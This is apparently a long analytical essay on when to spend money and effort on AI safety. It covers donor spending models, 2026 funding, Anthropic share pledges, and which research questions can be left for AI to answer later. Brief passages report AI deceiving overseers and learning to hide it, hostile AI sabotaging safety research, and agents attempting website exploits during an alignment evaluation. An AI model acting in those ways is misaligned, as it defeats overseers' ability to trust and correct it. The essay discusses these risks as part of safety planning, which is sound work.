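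The same reader found that the value of spending after the alarm depends on the units used for money. Cook and Corlouer assume that research rises with spending to the power 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. If a funder spends $100 million in a year and we count in millions, it gets 4.0 units of research before the alarm and 1.3 after. If we count in billions, it gets 0.5 before and 0.9 after, so changing the units alone makes research cheaper after the alarm than before it. Cook answered that the main results assume no alarm, and that in millions the effect at least has the intended direction. He planned to use the same exponent in both periods and multiply the result by a constant. This objection therefore doesn't undermine the table, but it does make the 36% and 56% unreliable.

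Another reader thought that lowering the bar for grants enough to spend that much would clearly be a terrible idea, and so suspected a mistake in the model. The reader's best guess was that extra spending could do harm, for instance by giving the community a reputation for extravagance. Funders might also have already paid for every project worth doing. The model doesn't allow for either possibility, because in it more spending always does some good.

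### A simpler model, and what a better forecast is worth

Michael Dickens, who also writes about the timing of donations, had built a much simpler model. A group of donors starts with a fixed sum and decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. AGI is safe if the total research done before it arrives exceeds some unknown amount, and otherwise everyone dies. If people survive, the donors benefit from the remaining money, and each doubling of that money adds the same benefit.

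If the median date for AGI is about 2050, the best plan is for donors to spend little or nothing while AGI is very unlikely, then about 3% of their capital a year in the decades around the median. If the median is 100 years away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that. If it is ten years away, the best plan is to spend 5% a year in the first decade, then 1% to 2% a year if AGI still hasn't come.

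Dickens agrees with Cook and Corlouer that shorter timelines call for faster spending, but his highest rate only matches their lowest. Much of the gap probably comes from how they value leftover money. Cook and Corlouer give it no value, while in Dickens's model running out of money is a disaster even if AGI goes well. In an earlier draft of his model, which also gave leftover money no value, the donors spent far more, and sometimes everything at once. Someone who cares only about existential risk should therefore expect to spend faster than Dickens's figures suggest.

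When a reader asked how the model would apply to labour, Dickens pointed out that people can store labour only by turning it into money or a larger workforce. He reran the model with a 20% return on building the workforce and a median date of 2050, starting from 1% of the capacity needed. The best plan was to do nothing but build capacity until 2050. This is an extreme version of Ord's advice, and it fails completely if AGI arrives in 2045.

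Cook and Corlouer apply a similar model to people and skills. In it, a community can build its capacity or "crunch", which means using capacity up on work that helps immediately. If the median forecast for AGI is 2030, the best rate of crunching is 5% to 10% of capacity a year. With later medians, it is at most about 3% for now. The heaviest crunching begins after the most likely arrival date, because the community is growing faster than the chance of AGI is falling. One reader wondered whether this odd result was enough to refute the model. The result depends heavily on the assumption that growth of 20% to 40% a year will continue.

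If spending should follow timelines, better forecasts seem worth paying for. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated their value by comparing a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. If a funder is nearly certain of the later forecast, then learns that the earlier one is right and adjusts its spending, it gains about 40%. A funder who makes the opposite discovery gains about 20%. His worked example for the main model gives 35% instead of 40%, a difference well within the error of the inputs.

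Funders gain little by adjusting their spending to small changes in their forecasts. Cook found little or no gain when a funder's confidence in one forecast moved by less than 10 percentage points, and not much more when it moved from 40% to 60%. An even mixture of his two forecasts has a median of 2030, and a mixture with 75% on the earlier one has a median of 2028, so 10 points corresponds to a shift of about a year. Revising a foundation's budget every time Kokotajlo revised his median would have taken a lot of work and gained almost nothing. The gain is larger when a funder learns that a confident view is wrong by a decade.

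### What funders spend in 2026

The main funder now spends much faster than the community did in 2022. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), in 2024 the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field building. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. By one estimate, all donors together will give about $1.6 billion to AI safety nonprofits in 2026.

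Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* implied in March 2026 that he was worth about $10 billion. If so, $1 billion for AI alone in one year is a tenth of his fortune. The true rate is uncertain, because some grants cover several years and other donors contribute. The estimate of his wealth may also leave out the couple's early stake in Anthropic, which Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that they moved into a nonprofit last year. But the old complaint that funders spend at most 3% of their money a year no longer applies to the largest of them.

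Coefficient Giving gives two reasons for the increase. It thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and it wants organisations to be ready to use the wave of new donations it expects. Because organisations need time to hire and plan, Coefficient Giving considers money received today more valuable than money received in two years.

Its recent grants reflect this. It gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It is also giving Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. It approved $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after first discussing the idea.

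Coefficient Giving says that staff time, more than money, now limits what it can do. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that the foundation increasingly looks for gaps in the field and recruits people to fill them, which takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications. To free up staff, it closed an open call for proposals that it would have liked to keep running. In Cook and Corlouer's terms, a shortage of grantmakers makes returns diminish faster within each year, which favours spreading the money over more years and hiring grantmakers early.

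### The money from Anthropic's shares

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money that depend on the company's shares. The table values each at the 23 November closing price of $87.64 a share.

| Source | Approximate value | When it could reach charities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company | $74 billion | No timetable announced |
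| Shares pledged by employees, plus the company's matching gifts | $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118 billion | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

These are upper limits on what donors might give, and nobody has reserved the money for AI safety. Charities working on global health, animal welfare and many other causes also hope for a share. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding. Employees can leave donations for years in donor-advised funds, which bring an immediate tax benefit but have no deadline for passing the money on. The amounts in the first two rows fell by a total of about $12 billion between the Thursday when trading began and the following Monday.

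Even so, if only 5% of those two rows went to AI safety, that would be about $7 billion, seven times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year. FTX is a warning, because charities that had received its money faced demands to return it. But Anthropic sells a real product, and Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, told Transformer that nobody could claw back donations of shares that employees had honestly earned, even if the price later collapsed.

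The timing of this money matters as much as the amount. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and most of the money won't be available before the middle of that year. If they are right, only donors who have cash today can fund work that must be done before such a system exists.

### Giving before or after it arrives

Kaufman argued in December 2025 that donors should give before the expected wave of new donations. Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. An extra $100,000 would add 10% to its budget this year but 1% next year. If each 10% increase does the same amount of good, a donor who waits a year would have to turn that $100,000 into $1 million to do as much good.

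In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that a donor who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly expect investments to grow 10 to 100 times. They argue that donors should save most of their money for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that decades of progress happen in a few years or less. They say AI workers could then replace scarce human staff, so charities could grow without hiring.

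Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that MacAskill's draft would have large donors give about 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. She and her colleagues at Manifund, which runs a platform for funding charitable projects, favor 30% to 50%. Spread evenly from August 2026, when she wrote, his figure is about 1.5% a year and theirs is 10% to 18%. MacAskill's rate is about half the rate that Cook and Corlouer considered too low in 2022.

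Her main objection is that future donors own AI shares too. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of this year's funding. If AI shares then rise tenfold, the donor has $10 billion, but the $100 billion a year she expects other donors to have grows to $1 trillion. The donor's share of the total falls from 50% to 1%.

A simple condition helps to compare the two positions. Suppose again that each percentage increase in a field's funding does the same good. Waiting is then better if

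G × A > F

where G is how many times the donor's investment grows, A is how many times better the later opportunities are, and F is how many times larger total funding becomes. In Carol N's example G is 10 and F is about 500, so later opportunities have to be about 50 times better. Pollard cites a lower estimate of the new giving, at least $37 billion a year from the leading American AI companies. That reduces the requirement to about 19 times. If only a tenth of that $37 billion went to AI safety, it would fall to a little over twice.

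So the dispute depends less on investment returns than on how much of the new money goes to the same work, and on how much more a dollar can buy once AI does the labour. Nobody has good estimates of either. The returns are also doubtful, since a tenfold rise from here would make Anthropic worth $15 trillion. A donor who bet on that rise and lost would have less to give in the case where AI progress had been slower and there was more time to use the money.

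Carol N also objects that if donors are handing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems to solve alignment, people have already lost much of their influence. Mowshowitz is harsher and calls MacAskill's position "bonkers" in a passage that one of her readers quotes. He argues that by then either the outcome will already be bad, or money will be plentiful and the best chances to use it will be gone. Carol N replies that MacAskill cares more than Mowshowitz does about how good the future is if humanity survives, and a donor with that aim might reasonably wait to see which futures are possible. Her case for giving sooner is much stronger for reducing the risk of AI takeover, since that has to happen before or during the explosion.

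MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge several weaknesses in the case for waiting. New money may crowd out the donations of those who wait. Donors may also lose their generous intentions in the meantime, although they could guard against this by irrevocably giving their money to an independent foundation. MacAskill worries that learning to give well at scale may require years of trial and error that no amount of AI labour can shorten. Forethought also says the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, who can give everything they have without exhausting the good opportunities.

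The two sides agree on more than their percentages suggest. According to Carol N, MacAskill thinks the best use of money now is often to fund things that will let donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. She agrees, and adds that ordinary donations already do much of this, because a charity that starts in 2026 will have staff, a reputation and a record of its mistakes by 2029. A foundation that waits until 2029 to look for its first grantee won't have these to draw on.

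The advice to give early is weakest for groups that the new money is unlikely to reach. METR doesn't accept donations from AI companies or their executives, because it evaluates their models. According to Transformer, Anthropic's employees are unlikely to give much to organisations such as PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the AI development that made them wealthy. These groups may be as short of money in 2028 as they are now, so donors who support them have good reason to save some of their money for later.

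## What can be left for AI systems to work out later

Researchers can leave a question for later and work on a different one now, though they can't save their hours as a funder saves money. Postponing a question makes sense if AI will soon do most of the research anyway. *Which questions can't we punt?*, a February 2026 essay by Forethought researcher Lizka Vaintrob and her co-authors, makes this case. It argues that people who work on AI strategy (how AI is likely to develop, and what to do about it) should favour questions whose answers somebody needs before AI can help much.

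There are already more open questions in AI strategy than anyone has time for. At some point AI, along with growing human interest, will make far more research possible. Vaintrob and her co-authors define an "early period" that ends a month or two after the capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times its present level. They roughly guess that this will take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15.

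Suppose 100 people study a question for five years, and AI then does as much work on it each year as 10,000 people would. After one year of AI work, the first 500 researcher-years make up less than 5% of the total. If nobody needed the answer before then, those 100 people could have spent the five years on something else and lost very little.

To grow a hundredfold in 1.5 years, research capacity would have to multiply by more than 20 each year. Over five years it would have to multiply by 2.5 each year, and over 15 years it would have to grow by only 36% a year. The number of people working on AI safety seems to have grown slightly faster than 36% a year between 2022 and 2025, so over 15 years human researchers could in principle supply the increase without AI, if the field could keep growing until it employed more than 100,000 people.

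### Which questions to answer first

Vaintrob and her co-authors assume that a question about the later stages of AI should wait unless someone can show that its answer matters early. They don't think a subject deserves early work just because it is important and neglected. One question they consider urgent is which of society's checks and balances will stop working once AI plays a large part in government and the economy, because people have to repair these before they fail. Another is whether early AI systems will help researchers or overwhelm them with convincing but worthless text.

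They divide most subjects instead of postponing them whole:

| Subject | Can probably wait | Worth doing now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI systems that could lead towards later ones |
| AI safety | Aligning a superintelligence that appears in a world much like today's | Making early systems safe enough to trust with later problems |
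| Coups | Defences against coups that only very advanced AI would make possible | Defences against nearer-term coups, and coalitions against later ones |
| Space | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | A little scoping, and concepts that will help later |
| AI welfare | How companies should respond to AI systems' reports about themselves | When AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and which early decisions will be hard to reverse |
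| Deals with AI | Exactly what goals would make a misaligned AI accept a deal | Whether AI able to make deals will exist before people want to make them |

They make an exception for some questions about basic concepts, such as what kind of thing an AI system is, or how beings with vastly different abilities could live together well. The answers might not matter for a long time, but finding them could take a long sequence of steps. AI might also learn to do research within existing concepts before it can invent better ones. If so, clearer concepts from people would make all the later AI work more useful. One commenter doubts that this research is worth prioritising, because it is the slowest and the hardest to evaluate.

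Even a question that can wait should get a little work now, enough for a rough first answer, because the judgement that it can wait may be wrong and a few days' work might show that. In the discussion of the essay, for example, one reader defends early work on AI welfare because companies may soon set norms that are hard to change, and good norms may be easy to set now.

Another reader points out that AI strategy is almost pure thought, whereas other preparations face delays that no amount of thought can remove. A network for detecting new pathogens takes time to build, so people can't postpone the question of whether they need one until just before they need it. A question is therefore deferrable only if

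date of AI help + time to find the answer + time to act on it ≤ date of need

Suppose AI systems become able to help in February 2031 and produce a good proposal for a law within a month. If the proposal then takes 51 months to become binding, as the EU's duties on general-purpose AI models did, the law will take effect in mid-2035. Anyone who thinks the world will need such a law by 2034 should work on the question now, even though AI would answer it better later.

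### How much the chance of AI help should change the work

In the main reply in the comments, Ord agrees that people should leave a topic alone if they know it will receive over 100 times as much work before anyone needs the results. But they don't know which topics these are, and this uncertainty greatly weakens the conclusion.

Suppose there is a probability q that later AI work makes today's work on a topic almost redundant, leaving it with at most a hundredth of its value. Otherwise no appreciable extra work gets done and today's work keeps its full value. The expected value, as a share of what it would be without any later AI work, is at most

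V = (1 − q) + q/100

If q is 50%, the work keeps about half its value. If q is 90%, it keeps about 11%, roughly a tenfold fall. The value would have to fall a hundredfold to justify ignoring the topic, and that happens only if q is close to 100%.

Ord defends slow projects on the grounds that a person's best option can easily be more than twice as good as the next one. For the same reason, he thinks that halving the value of a topic often shouldn't change what a person works on. Someone with an unusually promising idea about AI welfare might therefore be right to pursue it, even if there is a good chance that AI will overtake the work.

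He also calculates that if returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's models, a whole community should give a topic with a 50% chance of becoming redundant half as much work as an equally important topic that can't wait. A topic with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much. If the community had 1,000 researcher-years to divide between a deferrable topic and one that can't wait, the deferrable one would get about 333 in the first case and 91 in the second, both much more than a few days for a first answer.

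Ord assumes for simplicity that AI help will be either overwhelming or absent, and says he isn't sure how best to relax this assumption. One way is to suppose that three outcomes are equally likely: AI systems do no work on the problem, as much as people have done, or 100 times as much. With logarithmic returns, an extra hour of work then keeps about 50% of the value it would have without AI help, the same as in Ord's even-odds case. This figure depends far more on the chance of getting little help than on whether plentiful help means a hundredfold or a thousandfold increase.

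Cotton-Barratt, defending the essay, accepts the arithmetic but not Ord's framing of it. Work on a late-stage topic matters mainly if AI help doesn't arrive in time, so he thinks people should explicitly imagine that situation and ask how much good they could do in it. He expects it to be considerably worse than one with timely help, but isn't sure whether people today have more or less influence over it. If q is 90% and an hour of work does three times as much good when AI doesn't help in time, the hour keeps about 30% of its value instead of 10%. If people could do very little in such a bad situation, it keeps less than 10%.

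People may also be able to make timely AI help more likely. Cotton-Barratt thinks this could be an important way to influence the outcome, and the logarithmic model supports this view. If the difficulty of a problem spans three factors of ten, a hundredfold increase in work raises the chance of solving it by 67 percentage points. Raising the probability of such help from 50% to 51% then does as much good as a 10% increase in human work on the problem. This assumes that the AI's work is as good as the human work, and that somebody knows how to raise the probability.

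They disagree more sharply about whether anyone can be 90% confident of AI help. Cotton-Barratt thinks it is possible, because if progress becomes extremely fast, some of the things people eventually want to do will be far harder than others, so AI should have plenty of time to study the hardest ones beforehand. He compares this to someone before the industrial revolution predicting that people would be much better able to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. He also thinks AI tools for strategic research are such an obvious thing to build that they will probably be in use before the most drastic changes. He would stake part of the community's effort on this, but not all of it.

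Ord finds it hard to exceed 90% for more than a few topics, because the help could fail to arrive for several reasons. The fastest progress may happen inside a company whose tools outsiders can't use. People may need the answer earlier than they expect, because it takes time to get others used to an idea. AI may also become superb at engineering well before it is good at conceptual or philosophical work.

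I think Ord is right about questions whose answers have to persuade governments, and Cotton-Barratt is right about dividing up galaxies. Nobody needs to settle who owns galaxies before spacecraft can reach them, and it is hard to imagine building such spacecraft without a lot of AI research. A single figure for all late-stage questions would hide this difference.

### A burst of late research is no reason to wait

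Some people go further than Vaintrob and her co-authors and conclude from the promise of late research that safety researchers can achieve little before then. Steven Byrnes (2023) argues against this view in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*. He defines endgame safety as safety work done in the last moments before AI could get irreversibly out of control, or even afterwards. He accepts that some work has to happen then. For example, nobody can check an AGI's source code for bugs before it exists.

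Byrnes first rejects the idea of bringing this period forward so that the important work can begin. He argues that making AGI arrive N years sooner is like having every safety researcher hibernate for N years. The researchers do the same late work in either case, but if AGI comes sooner they lose the earlier work they could have done in those N years.

This holds only if the final period would be equally good whenever it came. After a reader complained that few people hold the crude version of the argument, Byrnes added a better one, in which the final period would last longer if it came early because there would be less spare computing power to fuel a sudden leap. He doubts this version too, since it relies on guessing which shortages will hold back AI and in what order.

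A commenter offers a different reason for haste, without fully endorsing it. Suppose three companies have the best models and one of them works mainly on safety, so that about a third of all automated research is safety research. If five less careful companies catch up over the next two years, the share falls to an eighth, a cut of more than 60%. Two extra years of human research might not make up for that if AI does nearly all the useful work. The commenter acknowledges that this argument relies on early AI being able to do the hard parts of alignment. The argument also depends on each company's priorities staying fixed. Persuading the other companies to do more safety research would help without giving up the two extra years.

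The second idea Byrnes rejects is that resources should move from today's researchers to later ones, because later ones will know more. They will, he replies, but they will be in a terrible hurry, since someone less careful may deploy AGI if they don't. Extra people can't do much to speed up what they need:

- Conceptual research seems likely to take years, and getting people to agree on its results may take more years. Scientists were slow to accept evolution and plate tectonics, and in many such cases the last doubters had to die first.
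- Safety may require complicated tools and infrastructure that people have to design, build and test.
- An organisation that hires very quickly ends up with people who know less and need more training.
- Early results about safety can influence which kind of AI developers build, but once one approach is close to success, a safer one will struggle to catch up.

AI labour would remove the hiring problem, but it weakens the other points on the list less. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that thousands of AI agents can sometimes do years of thinking in days, but legislators would still take longer than that to accept an unfamiliar idea.

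Byrnes also warns that researchers might find a fault without knowing how to fix it. They might discover that an AI deceives them, train it until they no longer detect the deception, and thereby teach it to hide better. Fixing the problem might require starting again with a different design, when nobody has time to do so.

Byrnes's argument is compatible with the advice to defer some questions. He would approve of someone leaving the law of superintelligent agents for later and spending the time on safety tests or on persuading people. He objects to doing nothing in the meantime, or to hurrying towards the final stage of AI development.

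### Giving AI something to continue

Deferring a question also looks less attractive if human work on it makes the later AI work better. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that this holds even for research that people have no hope of finishing themselves. A partly developed research programme can serve as an instruction to a future AI, which would otherwise rely more on its own judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, whereas interpretability and control of language models are more likely to be useful soon anyway.

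If he is right, the poor record of agent foundations so far matters less than it seems. The field only has to give the AI researchers of, say, 2029 better directions than they would otherwise get, even if it doesn't help align the language models of 2026.

Several readers find this too convenient. One accuses Nesov of offering people a way to feel better about what they are already doing. Another accepts that half a paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but guesses that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. Ord's formula gives the same discount for research with a 90% chance of becoming redundant. The same reader adds that a flawed theory could do harm by sending AI researchers in the wrong direction, and that working on it takes time away from today's models and policy.

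A further objection is that AI systems will research only what the people directing them choose. If the heads of AI companies don't respect a line of research, AI systems may never work on it, so its supporters should put a lot of effort into making it credible. One reply is that outsiders can already use nearly the best models for their own research and will probably remain able to do so. But if companies use most of their computing power for their own research, outsiders may get too little of it. And if progress becomes very fast, a model only 90 days behind the best could be far less capable. Ord also worries about this problem of access.

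People who are preparing work for AI to continue, rather than expecting to finish it themselves, should also postpone projects that need a lot of engineering, since AI will make engineering easier, and put more effort into explaining what the problem is and how to recognise a solution. One commenter on Vaintrob's essay compares this to hiring, which is easier for an employer who knows how to do the job.

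### Whether human and AI research add or multiply

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, 2025) describes two simple views of how human and AI contributions combine. On the additive view, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and people do some of it while AI does the rest. On the multiplicative view, people increasingly direct and judge research done by AIs, so the more people understand, the more they get out of each AI.

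The value of research today depends heavily on which of these views is right. Let H be the amount of human research and A the amount of AI research, and suppose again that returns are logarithmic. If the total is H + A, one more unit of human research is worth 1/(H + A). If the total is H × A, that unit is worth 1/H, because a 1% increase in human research raises the total by 1% however much AI research there is. When AI does 100 times as much research as people, an extra unit of human research is worth 101 times as much on the multiplicative view as on the additive one.

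Doing research now could still be better even if the truth lies well towards the additive end. If the total is H^0.1 × A^0.9, a 1% increase in human understanding raises it by only 0.1%, but a unit of human research is worth 0.1/H, which is still about ten times its value on the additive view.

Gietelink Oldenziel suggests that what people learn today might later be worth ten times as much in research output. He also thinks the multiplicative view favours ambitious ideas that the next generation of AI won't make obsolete. One reader supports him from experience, reporting that language models are useful only on subjects they almost understand already, because on others it is too hard to tell a right answer from a series of convincing wrong ones.

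Another reader doubts that a shortage of human supervisors will hold research back for long, and expects developers' inability to safely use their most capable AI to be a bigger obstacle. This reader would therefore work on scalable oversight, because it would help with every research topic at once. Gietelink Oldenziel objects that nobody can measure how likely an AI is to cause a catastrophe, so nobody can show that an oversight method has made a stronger AI as safe as a weaker one. The reader answers that it would be enough for a safety team to be equally worried about both AIs. A company could use that standard, but its reliability would depend on the team's judgement.

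In the same discussion, one commenter proposes three kinds of work for the time before AI does most of the research. The first is whatever people need to safely use AI systems as researchers. The second is work that AI won't speed up much, such as policy and very conceptual questions. The third is finding problems that a few years of human effort could turn into a form that AI can work on quickly. Mathematical theories of alignment may be an example of the third, if people can state the right conjectures for AI to prove.

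### A window of perhaps a year

All of this assumes there will be time to use the AI labour. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, thinks there may not be much. In an interview with Wiblin published by 80,000 Hours as *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy...* (2026), she says all the leading AI companies plan to shift much of AI's labour from making AI more capable to making it safe once AI starts to automate AI research. She expects perhaps a year or less between that point and uncontrollably powerful superintelligence.

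Cotra is fairly optimistic about using each generation of AI to help control the next. People have often used a technology to deal with the problems it created, as the police use cars to chase criminals who have cars. But a year is much less time than people have had to adjust to earlier technologies, and she sees several ways the plan could fail.

AI could be very good at AI research and poor at everything else, including safety research. People would then have, say, six months' warning but no AI labour that could help with safety. Companies also might not redirect their AI labour to safety research, because each would fear falling behind. When Cotra spoke in October 2025, no company had committed to redirecting a particular share of it. If the AI systems were already hostile, they would have a reason to sabotage the safety research.

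A short window leaves too little time for work with long physical or political delays, so Cotra would begin now on stockpiles of protective equipment, vaccine factories and systems for detecting pathogens. She would also begin spreading ideas that need years to become familiar, such as a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down. She would start helping government agencies adopt AI now too, because otherwise, she says, regulators will have "horses and buggies" while the companies they regulate have "fast cars".

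She also wants to lengthen the window, so that society moves through each stage of capability slowly enough to prepare for the next. Whether deferral works therefore depends on future politics as well as on technology. A researcher who leaves a question for the final year is relying on someone to have secured that year, and on a company to use some of it to work on the question.

### How much research AI does now

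By late 2026 there was some evidence about how close this is. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September, estimated that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate, which Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

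If the other 74% is the work that people would have done without Claude, total output is about 1.35 times what it would have been (1/0.74). This roughly fits Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but didn't yet believe it was twice as fast.

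On the same arithmetic, AI would have to lead 99% of the work to make research capacity 100 times larger. If the ratio of AI-led to human-led work kept growing as fast as it did between February and August, AI would reach that share around the middle of 2027, slightly before the early end of the range that Vaintrob and her co-authors give. Two measurements by a company with a stake in the result are a poor basis for a forecast, and the last few percent may be the hardest to automate. Still, the forecast is a reason to take the early end of their range seriously, and to defer only questions that could still be worked out if the period of AI help is short and chaotic.

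METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence for the November estimate of how much faster research there has become. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remain quite uncertain. Outsiders therefore have to decide which questions to leave for AI without seeing the best information about when AI will be ready.

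The 26% is also weak evidence about questions of strategy, since it concerns work inside an AI company, where much of the output is code that people can test. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, does work much closer to AI strategy. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summed up the result as "not yet" in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models scored 65% on average against the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

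Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. If Epoch graded both rounds the same way, Anthropic's best public model gained 17 points between reports published less than four weeks apart.

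So the models are improving quickly, but they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. These faults make it harder to hand over open-ended research to them. According to Wiblin, Ord similarly thinks current models may make steady progress on a clear measure, but haven't yet shown that they can produce rare creative ideas such as connectionism, the approach to AI that led to today's neural networks. The models' results support Vaintrob and her co-authors, who want people to work on better concepts now.

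There is some evidence that AI's research judgement is improving too. In an internal experiment, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The article describes this both as choosing a better step and as matching the human's judgement, which are different achievements. In either case, a person had already decided that the project was worth doing, whereas strategy research often consists of deciding which projects are worth doing.

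Leaving work to AI systems also requires trust as well as ability. In October 2026, AI agents attempted exploits on Epoch's website during an outside company's alignment evaluation, according to an incident report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. An agent that behaves like this might still do good research, but someone would have to watch it closely, which would use up the human time that deferral was supposed to save.

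The most worrying result for deferral is that the models in Epoch's November test preferred their own output to better work by people. If AI does 100 times as much research as people do, people won't be able to read it all and will probably ask AI to choose what they should read. A team that postpones a question can prepare for this by answering a small part of it now and keeping examples of good and bad answers that people have graded. Before handing the question to AI, the team can check whether the AI's grades for those examples match the human ones.
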